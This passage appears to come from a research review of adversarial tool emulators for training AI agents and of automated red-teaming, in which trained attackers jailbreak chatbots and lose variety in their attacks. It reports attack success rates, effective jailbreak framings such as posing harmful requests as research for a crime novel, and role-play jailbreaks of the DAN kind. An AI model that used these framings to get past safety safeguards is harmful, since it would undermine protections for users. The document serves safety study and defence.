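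AdvGame also includes a version in which the attacker learns only the correct output format, which makes it close to a prompted attacker. With this fixed attacker, the rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6%. On HarmBench, another safety test, the two versions were almost equal, at 4.7% with the trained attacker and 5.1% with the fixed one. The evidence for the swapped reward is harder to interpret. Self-RedTeam, an earlier zero-sum method, left a rate of 41.1% on WildJailbreak, but it also shares weights between attacker and defender and uses a different training algorithm. When Paulus and colleagues ran their own game with GRPO, the closest match to Self-RedTeam, the rate was 22.3%. That comparison still changes both the reward and the weight sharing, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

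### Predictions that experiments can test

The formula for the penalized optimum predicts how much training should change the frequency of each type of fault in the emulator's replies. To test this, researchers can freeze the agent, sort the replies by fault type, and measure each type's failure rate and its frequency before and after training. If training has reached the optimum, the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial frequency, plotted against the failure rate, should fall on a straight line with slope 1/β. A shallower line would suggest that training stopped early. Damaging faults that fall far below the line would suggest that the emulator stopped sampling them too soon. Without these measurements, researchers can't tell whether a drop in variety comes from the objective, sampling, or a badly chosen β.

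Testing for impossible faults is simpler. A strong reference agent attempts the tasks with the emulator's faults in place, and the experimenter tracks the share of tasks it never solves. That share should grow during training under a plain failure reward and stay low under a regret or bell-shaped reward.

Testing the 50% target requires separate agents, each trained for the same number of runs against emulators that hold its success rate near 20%, 50% or 80%. Theory predicts the largest average updates at 50%, but it doesn't predict which agent will cope best with faults from other sources, which requires a separate test.

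Experimenters can detect cycling only if they save the agent and emulator at regular intervals and test each saved agent against emulators from other points in training. A late agent that fails against an early emulator has forgotten something, even if it scores well against the current one. The experiment should also include an agent trained on a fixed random mixture of faults for the same number of runs. If that agent handles unfamiliar faults as well as the co-trained one, the developer didn't need to train the emulator.

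## Studies of prompted emulators

Ruan and colleagues presented ToolEmu in 2024 to test agents that handle bank accounts, door locks and traffic systems. It used GPT-4 to emulate the tools, and was an early demonstration that a language model with fixed weights can expose realistic agent failures.

### Telling the emulator what could go wrong

ToolEmu has two emulators that differ only in their prompts. The standard emulator receives the tool specifications and the user's instruction, and generates plausible tool outputs. The adversarial emulator also receives a description of what could go wrong in the test case, and sets up a simulated world in which that is likely to happen.

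If the note for the flight agent warns of a booking that clashes with a meeting, the adversarial emulator might return a calendar with two similarly named meetings, one of them at noon. The tools still work, and an agent that asks the user which meeting counts will avoid the clash. Many of ToolEmu's difficulties are of this kind, so its results are better evidence of carelessness in agents than of how agents handle timeouts or stale data.

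The test set has 144 cases and covers 36 toolkits with 311 tools. Seven of the toolkits, including one for traffic control, had no public equivalent. GPT-4 drafted the specifications and cases, and people filtered and edited them. The user never intends harm, but each instruction leaves out something important. In one case, the user asks the agent to delete some files to free disk space but doesn't say which files. After each run, GPT-4 reads the transcript and flags any risky failure.

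Human annotators then checked the flagged failures. A failure counted as true if the emulated replies could have come from real tools and the risk was genuine.

| | Standard emulator | Adversarial emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged failures that were true | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Test cases with a true failure | 39.6% | 50.0% |
| Emulations that were realistic | 91.9% | 85.6% |

The risk note therefore raised the yield of true failures by about a quarter but made the emulator somewhat less realistic. GPT-4 flagged about 55 of every 100 cases with the standard emulator and 73 with the adversarial one (the second row divided by the first). Only about 10 of the 18 extra flags were true failures. A tester who reads every transcript can tolerate the other eight, but an automatic training loop would treat them as real.

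Ruan and colleagues also rebuilt seven of the failures, all from a ChatGPT agent using a command line, on an actual virtual machine. Six recurred. Rebuilding them took eight hours, compared with 15 minutes for the emulation. Seven cases from one tool are a small sample, and a command line is probably among the easiest tools for a language model to imitate, because its training text contains so much terminal output.

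Judging may be the weakest part of the method, because the annotators often disagreed about what counted as unsafe. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.480 between annotators for safety ratings. It was 0.478 between GPT-4 and the annotators, so by this measure GPT-4 was as good a judge as a person.

Agents that achieve little can also score well on safety. In ToolEmu, an agent that takes no action never fails. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model failed in 45.0% of cases and the 13-billion-parameter version in 54.6%, a difference Ruan and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's incompetence. Anyone who trains an agent against an emulator therefore has to measure whether the agent still completes its tasks.

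### Training an agent on the failures

ToolEmu finds failures but doesn't fix them. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of emulators to produce training data. Its method, AutoSafe, starts from a list of ten harmful outcomes, such as financial loss or a privacy leak. GPT-4o writes user instructions that could lead to one of them, and an agent begins the task. After each action, GPT-4o uses a separate prompt to judge whether the action is safe. If it is safe, the emulator returns a reply and the run continues. If it is unsafe, the method saves everything that led up to it.

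The adversarial emulator is also a prompted model, and its prompt includes a note on the task's risks. In one example, the user asks the agent to post a manuscript file's contents on Twitter. The standard emulator returns a cheerful sentence about joy as the file's contents, while the adversarial emulator returns a paragraph that reveals the user's pay and insults a colleague. An agent that posts this paragraph without flagging it does damage.

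The agent then retries the saved situation with written feedback on its mistake until the judge accepts its action. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the accepted actions. They trained only the agent, using imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

On 50 scenarios derived from ToolEmu's tasks, the share of safe actions rose after training from 20% to 58% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 36% to 78% for a 9-billion-parameter GLM model. Adding safety requirements to the agent's prompt instead raised the shares to only 28% and 38%. When Zhou and colleagues left two types of risk out of training, the agents still improved by 28% on those types and came within four points of agents trained on all types.

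The best evidence comes from 32 terminal commands that annotators had found risky on real systems. No emulator generated these cases. The number the Llama model handled safely rose from 10 (31.3%) to 20 (62.5%), and the other three models improved by 25 to 31 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues also checked by hand whether the agents still completed their tasks. Completion rates rose sharply, from 40% to 91.8% for the Llama model on the ToolEmu-derived tasks, so the agents were not safe simply because they did nothing. But such a large increase suggests that fine-tuning also taught the smaller models to use tools properly, and some of the safety gain may come from that general skill.

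It's harder to say how much the adversarial replies contributed to the results, because none of the main comparisons trains an agent on the standard emulator's output alone. The comparisons are with an untrained agent, a safety prompt and a step in which the agent reflects before acting. Also, only 26% of the scenarios in the method's own test set contain a malicious tool reply. In the rest, the danger comes from the user's instruction or from the agent's carelessness with ordinary data.

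### Can agents learn from emulated tools at all?

Two projects without an adversary address whether an agent can learn anything useful from replies that a language model has made up, which is worth checking before asking whether emulated faults help. Both test their agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools that really execute to serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company.

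The larger gains in Li and colleagues' work come from imitation. Their method, Simia, uses GPT-5 and o4-mini to write 90,000 complete conversations, including the user's messages, the agent's calls and the tools' replies, from about 5,000 examples. Fine-tuning on these conversations raised Qwen3-8B's average on the airline and retail tasks from 23.8% to 49.3%, compared with 35.7% for fine-tuning on the original examples. But one model writes each conversation in a single pass, so no emulator has to respond to an agent it doesn't control.

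Their reinforcement learning experiment does test that. In it, o4-mini answers each of the agent's tool calls and decides at the end whether the task succeeded. After 64 training steps, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.0% on τ²-Bench. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained more on OfficeBench, a test of office software, improving from 42.6% to 49.6%. So an agent can improve by interacting with a prompted emulator, though the gain on τ²-Bench was small.

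Tang and colleagues' method, TRUSTEE, replaces the strong emulator with a frozen Qwen3-8B, which also generates the tasks, simulates the user and grades the result. When the agent was also a Qwen3-8B, it improved on all six test sets. Its score on multi-turn tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, rose from 39.9% to 46.4%, and its three τ²-Bench scores each rose by two to three points. A 4-billion-parameter agent improved on four of the six sets, stayed level on one and declined slightly on the other.

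An emulator evidently doesn't have to be more capable than the agent it trains. Emulated tools also compared well with executable ones. EnvScaler, which uses proprietary models to write working environments as code, brought the 8-billion-parameter agent to 44.5% on the multi-turn tasks. With the 4-billion-parameter agent, however, EnvScaler did better than TRUSTEE on those tasks and in two of the three τ²-Bench domains.

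TRUSTEE and Simia both aim to make emulated tools behave normally. The skills their agents learn carry over to real tools, which makes training with prompted adversarial emulators more plausible, but neither paper tests whether deliberate faults improve training.

### Adjusting the amount of trouble

NoisyAgent, from *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), runs real executable tools and uses a fixed 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to tamper with some of their replies. The model can replace a reply with an error, cut it short, make it misleading or pad it with irrelevant detail. It also makes simulated users vaguer or less consistent. Reinforcement learning updates only the agent, a Qwen3 model with 8 or 32 billion parameters. A separately trained model grades the results, and the model that writes the faults receives no reward.

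The faults adapt through a schedule. For each task, some of the agent's runs are clean and at most half are noisy. The method compares the two success rates:

Δ = success rate in clean runs − success rate in noisy runs

Training begins without noise. Whenever Δ for a type of noise falls below 0.05, the method increases both the share of noisy runs and the difficulty of the noise. If the flight agent books correctly in 60% of clean runs and 40% of noisy ones, Δ is 0.20 and the noise stays the same. Once the agent reaches 56% in noisy runs, Δ is 0.04 and the method makes the noise more frequent and more difficult.

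The clean runs serve as a control group, so failures that would have happened anyway aren't attributed to a fault. Hashmi and colleagues solved the same problem by replaying successful runs. A permanent outage can't make the schedule add noise either, because it keeps the gap between clean and noisy success rates wide. But an agent that succeeds in only 3% of clean runs and 1% of noisy runs also has a gap below 0.05, although it copes with neither. The researchers may have avoided this by filtering the training tasks by difficulty, but an agent starting on a very hard set of tasks could get more noise when it needs less.

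Chen and colleagues separated the parts of the method on food-delivery tasks with the 8-billion-parameter agent. The scores are averages over four evaluation runs.

| Training | Score with noise | Score without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean runs only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every run | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Mixed runs, fixed noise | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Mixed runs, scheduled noise | 21.50% | 22.25% |

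Mixing in noise at a fixed level added four points on the noisy tasks, and the schedule added another 1.5. All the scores are multiples of a quarter of a point, which fits 100 tasks attempted four times each. With 400 attempts, the sampling error on each score would be about two points, so the schedule's benefit could easily be chance. The harm from putting noise in every run is clearer, because that agent did worse than one trained without noise, even on the noisy tasks. For developers of adversarial emulators, the share of runs left free of noise may matter more than how well the emulator adapts.

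The complete method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all six domains and at both model sizes. On noisy airline tasks, the 32-billion-parameter agent scored 46.0%, compared with 39.0% for the same algorithm without noise. Prompted noise therefore quite likely helps, though it is less clear how far the benefit extends to unfamiliar faults. An overlapping group of researchers created the noisy benchmark, which sorts noise into the same two families, from users and from tools. The appendix also lists tasks from the underlying benchmarks as training data. Both agents had that advantage, so the comparison between them remains valid, but neither score comes from an independent test.

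Training with noise may have taught the agent to carry out the final action once it had the information it needed. In the shop domain, the trained agent completed 23 tasks under noise that the untrained agent didn't. In 78% of them, the untrained agent collected all the necessary information but never carried out the final action. In one case, after meeting errors and corrupted fields, it confirmed which items the user wanted to return, then started recommending desk lamps instead of processing the return.

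### Adjusting the tasks

NoisyAgent's schedule adjusts to how often the agent fails but not to how it fails, so a failed booking has the same effect whether the agent misread a date or gave up after a timeout. In *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a prompted language model called the Controller periodically reads transcripts from a sample of the agent's failed and successful runs and lists recurring mistakes. A second prompted model, the Proposer, writes new tasks that provoke those mistakes. If the agent keeps choosing the wrong version of a product, the next tasks involve several products with similar names, sizes and colors.

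To keep the new tasks solvable, the Proposer first executes a sequence of tool calls in the environment and then writes a user request that those calls fulfill, so each task has at least one working solution before the agent sees it. An adversarial emulator could similarly choose a way for the agent to recover, such as retrying or using a second search tool, and then write a fault that still allows that recovery.

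SENTINEL trains only the agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and uses tools that actually execute instead of emulated ones. On τ²-Bench's retail tasks, the agent succeeded 66.4% of the time before training, 69.0% after reinforcement learning on a fixed set of generated tasks, and 74.9% after training with SENTINEL. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts was 43.2%, 47.4% and 51.2%, respectively.

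The researchers repeated the experiment with an agent first fine-tuned on example conversations. It scored 74.3% before further training, 68.1% after training on the fixed tasks and 78.1% after training with SENTINEL. The drop suggests that the fixed-task run went wrong, and the paper mentions repeated tool-call loops as a possible cause. The 3.8-point gain over the starting agent is therefore a better estimate of SENTINEL's value here than the 10-point gap between the two training methods.

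Neither experiment quite isolates the value of diagnosing failures. The fixed tasks came from an earlier generation method, so they may differ from SENTINEL's in quality as well as purpose. A cleaner control would have the Proposer write the same number of tasks without the Controller's report.

The Controller's findings changed as the agent improved. Early on, the agent often left out a required step, such as calculating a price difference. Later it chose the right action but took it without asking for the confirmation that company policy required. A list of mistakes written before training could have included both, but its author would have had to guess when each would matter.

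### Adjusting the help

Adaptation can also make the tools easier to use. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of an agent that guesses two airport codes, receives the error "No available route for the given airports" and tells the user that no flight exists. A plain failure reward doesn't show the agent that it should have looked up the codes first.

SEAL labels each turn with one of seven outcomes, such as a missing tool call or a wrong final state. It uses the labels to add hints to the observations in later training runs, based on the agent's recurring mistakes, and to give more weight to runs whose mistakes are easy to identify and repair. Fixed rules produce the labels, and the hints are deterministic additions or templates. No language model simulates the environment, and only the agent learns. The researchers remove all hints before testing.

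With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent, accuracy on 400 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard was 14.00% before training, 30.75% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 40.25% with SEAL. Hu and colleagues also tested each part separately:

| | Equal weight for every run | Weight by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hints | 34.75% | 35.50% |
| Hints matched to failures | 34.50% | 40.25% |

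Fixed hints account for four of the 9.5 points that SEAL adds to ordinary training. Neither matching the hints to the agent's failures nor the weighting made a difference alone, but together they added the other 5.5 points, possibly because the agent learns nothing under GRPO from a task it always fails. A well-chosen hint can produce a few successes on such a task, and the weighting can have an effect only once there are some. However, Hu and colleagues report one training run per condition, and the sampling error on each score is about 2.4 points, so an interaction this large needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

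The same logic applies to an adversarial emulator. If the flight agent never recovers from a stale fare, the emulator could temporarily make the fare's date more prominent, perhaps with a warning that the price may have changed. Once the agent recovers in some runs, the emulator can remove the warning. A reward for agent failure would instead encourage the emulator to make the stale fare harder to notice.

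### How much adaptation adds

NoisyAgent, SENTINEL and SEAL each include a version that trains the same agent without adapting to it. The table gives success rates, which can't be compared across rows because the tasks and agents differ.

| System | What adapts | Before reinforcement learning | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyAgent, noisy delivery tasks | Amount and difficulty of noise | 11.75% | 20.00% | 21.50% |
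| SENTINEL, retail tasks | Content of new tasks | 66.4% | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| SENTINEL, after fine-tuning | Content of new tasks | 74.3% | 68.1% | 78.1% |
| SEAL, multi-turn tasks | Hints and training weights | 14.00% | 34.75% | 40.25% |

Adaptation gave better results in every row, and no row involves a trained adversary. SENTINEL and SEAL, which examine how the agent fails, gained more than NoisyAgent, which only adjusts the amount of noise. The larger gains may not come from diagnosis, because the three systems also differ in what they change. Only NoisyAgent injects faults, while SENTINEL changes what users ask for and SEAL makes tool use easier.

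These experiments have not tried giving SENTINEL's list of recurring mistakes to the model that writes NoisyAgent's faults, while keeping the clean runs as a control. This would give the prompted emulator a record of what has made the agent fail. Frozen attackers, the usual baseline in co-training experiments, lack such a record.

### How varied are prompted faults?

In theory, rewarding an emulator when the agent fails will make its replies less varied, but this matters only if the prompted emulator's replies were varied to begin with. The published figures mostly describe the test cases rather than the emulator's replies. In ToolEmu, each of the nine risk types makes up between 5.9% and 19.0% of the total. The exponential of the entropy of these shares, which gives the number of equally common types that would be just as varied, is 8.3. People and GPT-4 set this very even spread when they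 wrote the cases, before the emulator had returned any replies.

Zhou and colleagues give a similar breakdown, in which financial loss accounts for 16.4% of their own test set and ethical violations for 7.3%. They also sample the emulator's replies at a fairly high temperature to encourage variety. Tang and colleagues noticed that an adaptive curriculum can reduce variety even when the emulator isn't trained, because every task in a batch has the same difficulty setting. For example, a detailed system prompt would always come with an expert user. To counter this, they sometimes draw the settings at random. These precautions are sensible, but neither they nor the breakdown measures how varied the tool replies are.

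A researcher could easily measure this by sampling a few hundred replies from one conversation history, sorting them by fault type and applying the same formula. In the four-fault example from the theory, the untrained emulator has 3.6 effective fault types. Training with β = 0.1 reduces this to 2.8, and training with β = 0.02 reduces it to 1.1. A prompted emulator that returns rate-limit errors 95% of the time would already have almost as little variety as the emulator trained with β = 0.02, so training could reduce it only slightly further.

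### What a prompt can miss

Every system here needs a source of ideas about what might go wrong. ToolEmu gets them from the people who wrote its test cases, AutoSafe from ten harmful outcomes, and NoisyAgent from four ways to corrupt a tool reply. These lists can be broad and still leave gaps. For example, "misleading" covers a fare quoted in the wrong currency after the user has changed the travel date, but the model that writes the faults may never generate one like it.

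SENTINEL draws on the agent's own failures, so it can find mistakes that nobody listed, but only those that have already happened. If the search tool never returns a stale fare, no transcript shows the agent mishandling one. SENTINEL can also miss weaknesses that rarely appear. With the published settings, the Controller runs after every 12 batches of 16 tasks, with eight attempts at each task, or once every 1,536 attempts. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 attempts is absent from about 74% of the intervals between runs, and the Controller reads only a sample of the attempts in each interval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee coverage of rare situations and suggest adding a few hand-designed stress tests.

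A trained emulator also has to find a fault by chance before it can exploit it. It may have an advantage because it does not need to describe the fault, so it could keep using an odd combination of replies that nobody would have thought to describe. The experiments with prompted emulators cannot show how often this happens, because none of them compares its faults with those found through reinforcement training.

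Such a comparison would freeze the agent and give a prompted and a trained emulator the same number of runs. The researcher would then look for types of fault that broke the agent and that only one emulator had found. For each type that only the trained emulator found, she could add a description to the prompted emulator's prompt and run it again. If the agent then fails as often as it did with the trained emulator, the prompted emulator was already able to produce the fault and only needed a description of it. In that case, a developer could use reinforcement learning to discover new faults, then add them to a prompt and choose how often each one appears.

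## Red-teaming experiments on whether training narrows the attacker

Researchers have compared prompted and trained attackers since 2022. These attackers write messages to chatbots rather than tool replies, but the experiments show how much training increases an attacker's success and reduces the variety of its attacks.

### An early trade-off

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, as both attacker and target. The attacker wrote opening questions, a Gopher chatbot answered them, and a classifier classified each answer as offensive or not.

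Perez and colleagues compared several versions of the attacker. The zero-shot version had a one-line prompt that asked for questions. The few-shot version also saw five earlier questions, sampled with a strong preference for those that had provoked offensive answers. A supervised version learned by imitating successful questions, and they then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using three strengths of KL penalty. The table also includes questions written by people other researchers had paid to provoke chatbots. Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with that of the others, so a higher number means more repetition.

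| Source of questions | Offensive answers | Self-BLEU | Three-word sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot prompt | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised training | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
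| Paid human writers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the weak penalty, the trained attacker succeeded eleven times as often as the zero-shot one, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it had settled on one hypothetical scenario. Much of the variety disappeared when Perez and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight only slightly, from 0.40 (strong) to 0.35 (medium). A developer who picks a penalty in advance could easily pick one that is slightly too weak and lose much of the variety.

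The few-shot attacker, the closest match to a prompted emulator with a record of past failures, doubled the success rate and lost little variety. A smaller attacker with 7 billion parameters did even better when its prompt favored successful questions more heavily. Its success rate rose from 4.3% to 13.4%, about the same as the large attacker trained with the strong penalty, while its Self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. Part of that gain came from cruder questions, since 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, up from 5%. On this target, examples in the prompt could replace light training but not heavy training, because no prompted attacker came near 42%.

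In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper, Lin and colleagues trained attackers and found that the attackers' output lost its variety unless the reward included a diversity term.

### A strong attacker with few framings

Newer attackers are much stronger. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues present AdvGRPO, which uses GRPO to train an attacker, first against a fixed model and then in alternation with a defender that also learns. They tested each attacker before and after training, with the same instructions, on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that could send GPT-4.1 only one message succeeded on 23.3% of requests before training and 79.1% after. When it could send several messages and read the replies in between, it succeeded on 59.1% before training and 90.0% after.

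Reading the target's answers therefore added 36 percentage points without any training. The prompted attacker had no record of what had worked on other requests, so these figures probably overstate what only training can achieve. The gap in the single-message setting is still too large to dismiss.

The trained attacker presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel, changing only the phrasing. Its token entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next word is, fell during training. But the paper's diversity scores compare only trained attackers, so they don't measure how varied the attacks were before training.

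Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrowness weakened the defender. Co-training a 7-billion-parameter defender with the 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced the attack success rate from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, another safety test. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. AdvGame's defender had a lower rate on DAN, 10.3%. Narrow attacks are a plausible explanation for the difference, but AdvGame also uses a different reward and training algorithm, and the comparison doesn't measure how varied AdvGame's attacks were.

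The researchers saved a checkpoint of the defender as soon as the attack reward leveled off, because they believed further training could only make the defender overfit to the attacker's few strategies.

### Measuring the loss

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) aimed to reproduce the collapse and measure it against a proper baseline. The attacker is again a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the defender is Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each iteration, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier awards 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. GRPO trains the attacker on these rewards. After every two attacker updates, the defender learns to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it gave.

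Tava's measure is attack diversity retention. After each update, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it never trains on. A text encoder turns every attack into a vector, so that attacks with similar meanings lie close together. If d(b) is the average cosine distance between attacks on request b, then

retention = Σ d(b) after training / Σ d(b) before training

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the attacks kept 60% of their spread.

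Three runs ended with retention of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 attacker updates. Over the same updates, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

Retention didn't decline steadily. It rose to 1.41 after one update in one run and reached 1.66 after two updates in another. After eight updates, retention in the three runs was 1.08, 0.84 and 0.79, and none met Tava's criterion for a clear loss, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie below 0.75. Stopping there would have given much weaker evidence of narrowing. Tava ended the runs after seeing that all three intervals had dropped below 0.75, so the final intervals probably make the loss look somewhat clearer than it is.

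Length also affects the measure, because trained attacks were up to twice as long and the encoder places longer texts closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, final retention rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length accounts for about a fifth of the apparent loss. The length-matched intervals are still below 1, but no longer entirely below 0.75.

The attacker's mix of strategies also changed. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three iterations to 63% in the last three. But the effective number of strategies across the runs, calculated with the formula used earlier for fault types, fell only from 3.8 to 3.0. One run ended with about two effective strategies and another with about four, yet both lost 37% of their spread. An attacker can evidently become more repetitive within each strategy without giving any up,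 and a measure based on embeddings doesn't distinguish this from a loss of strategies.

### What happens with a frozen defender

The defender was learning in all of these runs, so they couldn't show whether co-training causes the narrowing. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) adds three runs: one with a frozen defender, one in which the attacker learns at half the usual rate, and a new co-trained run for comparison. The table reports success as the share of attacks that beat the original, untrained defender.

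| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Retention at iteration 24, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Success at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker trained against a frozen defender narrowed first. Its retention fell below 0.75 at iteration 10, compared with iteration 16 for the co-trained attacker, but by iteration 24 the two had almost the same retention. The co-trained attacker also beat the original defender more often than the attacker trained only against that defender. If that held up in more runs, training against a changing defender would produce a stronger attacker as well as one that stays varied for longer.

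Halving the learning rate mostly delayed both the attacker's success and its loss of variety. At iteration 12 that attacker had kept all its variety but succeeded only 16% of the time. When each attacker was succeeding 40% to 50% of the time, retention of variety averaged 0.93 with co-training, 0.68 with the frozen defender and 0.75 at half the learning rate. These averages rest on one to four checkpoints per run. At success rates of 70% or more, the co-trained attacker's advantage over the one with the frozen defender was smaller, with retention of 0.55 against 0.51.

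An attacker can succeed well before training narrows it. At iteration 8, the co-trained attacker could break 92% of the test requests within eight attempts, and its retention was 1.1.

Each condition had only one run, which limits what the comparison can show. The co-trained and frozen-defender runs had identical settings through iteration 2, yet their retention already differed by 0.16. Tava compares the frozen-defender result at iteration 12 with four co-trained runs, which averaged 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The frozen-defender result is three standard deviations below that average, but with only four runs to estimate the spread, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.08. The attacker therefore probably narrows earlier against a frozen defender, but this is not established. Retention at iteration 24 varied much less among the earlier runs, so the finding that both conditions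 ended with similar retention is somewhat more credible. However, Tava planned only the comparisons up to iteration 12 and extended the runs after seeing those results, so the later results are exploratory.

### Six possible causes

Tava tests six explanations using the comparisons between runs and a saved record of every training attack and its reward. The analyses of that record are exploratory, as are the results after iteration 12.

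Tava rules out the simplest explanation, that the training code selected a narrow sample. In each iteration, 1,170 to 1,490 attacks carried a learning signal, and the attacker trained on at most 512 of them. The selected attacks were 98% to 101% as varied as the full set.

A few very large updates can't be the main cause of the narrowing, because the attacker with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost 30% of its spread. Most updates left the attacker's average KL divergence from the base model below 3, but one early update in the frozen-defender run took it to 2,562. Such updates may have made the narrowing start earlier, since the runs with the largest jumps were also the first to narrow.

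The narrowing is real, but it is less clear how much of it reflects a loss of strategies. By the last four iterations, 83% to 88% of the co-trained attacker's messages began with the same four words, up from 7% to 16% around iteration 9. The attackers weren't copying whole passages, since a count of shared three-word sequences found almost no increase in overlap between attacks on the same request. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of strategies became more even while attacks within each strategy grew more alike. Length explains part of the decline here too, and only one encoder produced the scores, so the measure may exaggerate the narrowing.

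The attacker narrowed even against a frozen defender, so narrowing doesn't require defender training to close off attacks one after another until few still work. However, Tava's defender learned very little per round, with about 12 optimizer steps each time, and late in training 57% to 65% of the attacks still beat the current defender. A defender that kept pace with the attacker might have a different effect.

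The remaining two explanations are compatible. Some attacks work better than others, even against a fixed defender. Across the three runs, a new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. Attacks with the most common opening were 5 to 16 points more likely to succeed. This advantage could come from a weakness in the defender or a bias in the judge, which in Tava was a single classifier with no human check.

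The reward would then amplify that advantage, because it depends only on success. In all 72 comparisons from the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in the full set. A random subset would be about as varied as the full set, so the reward favored a narrower group of attacks from the first iteration.

This is the best-supported explanation, but it assumes that updates made the successful attacks more probable, which Tava didn't measure. In the earlier runs, strategies that were overrepresented among the winners showed almost no tendency to grow in the next iteration (correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). Changing only the reward would test the assumption directly.

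The formula for the penalized optimum shows that a small advantage is enough for one pattern to dominate there. With Tava's KL coefficient of 0.005, an advantage of 10 percentage points would multiply the odds of a pattern by exp(20), or about 485 million. GRPO strengthens this effect by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Tava's attackers were still far from that optimum after 24 updates, so the KL penalty can't explain why their decline eventually slowed.

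### Does co-training preserve variety?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their method is Self-RedTeam, whose defender Paulus and colleagues compared with AdvGame's. A single model rewrites a seed request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, it reasons privately before it writes.

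Liu and colleagues compared this self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender. The fixed-defender attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The effective number of strategies was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on sentence embeddings.

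Tava's attacker also narrowed faster against a frozen defender, but the two projects' results conflict on whether co-training preserves variety or only delays its loss. At least four differences between the projects could explain the conflict.

Training length is the most obvious difference between the two experiments. Liu and colleagues stopped training after 200 steps, and their attacker wrote one attack for each request sampled from a pool of 26,000 seed requests. Tava's attacker reused the same 96 requests in every iteration and wrote 384 attacks for each. It was also more varied than the untrained attacker from iteration 3 to iteration 9, so if training had stopped there, the two papers might have reported the same result.

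The baselines also differ, because the 17.8% figure compares self-play with an attacker that had already narrowed. An attacker can be more varied than that one and still have lost much of its original variety. In Tava's data, the average distance between attacks on different requests, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues measured, fell from 0.232 to 0.136 with co-training and to 0.124 with the frozen defender. The co-trained attacker was thus about 10% more varied than the other, but it had lost 41% of its initial spread. The difference in baselines doesn't fully explain the discrepancy, though, because Liu and colleagues also report that variety stayed high throughout self-play, averaged over three runs.

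The strength of the defender may matter more. In Self-RedTeam, the defender ended up giving harmless answers almost every time, and the attacker's success declined. An attacker that rarely wins has no winning pattern to converge on. It also gets some of its reward for following the required format and keeping the seed's original intent, which it can earn even when it loses. Its attacks may therefore stay varied partly because they rarely succeed. Liu and colleagues don't compare the attackers at equal success rates, which would help to settle this.

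Finally, co-training alone wasn't enough to keep attacks varied in their experiments. Without private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, below those of the attacker with the fixed defender. The fixed-defender attacker kept the intent of its seed only about 60% of the time and drifted towards recurring topics, so its score was low partly because it didn't follow the seed. Tava's attacker wrote no private reasoning and received no separate reward for staying on topic.

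The two sets of results are compatible if co-training delays narrowing and a strong defender extends the delay. Testing this would require running Self-RedTeam for several times as long, sampling several attacks from each seed, and comparing them with attacks from the untrained attacker.

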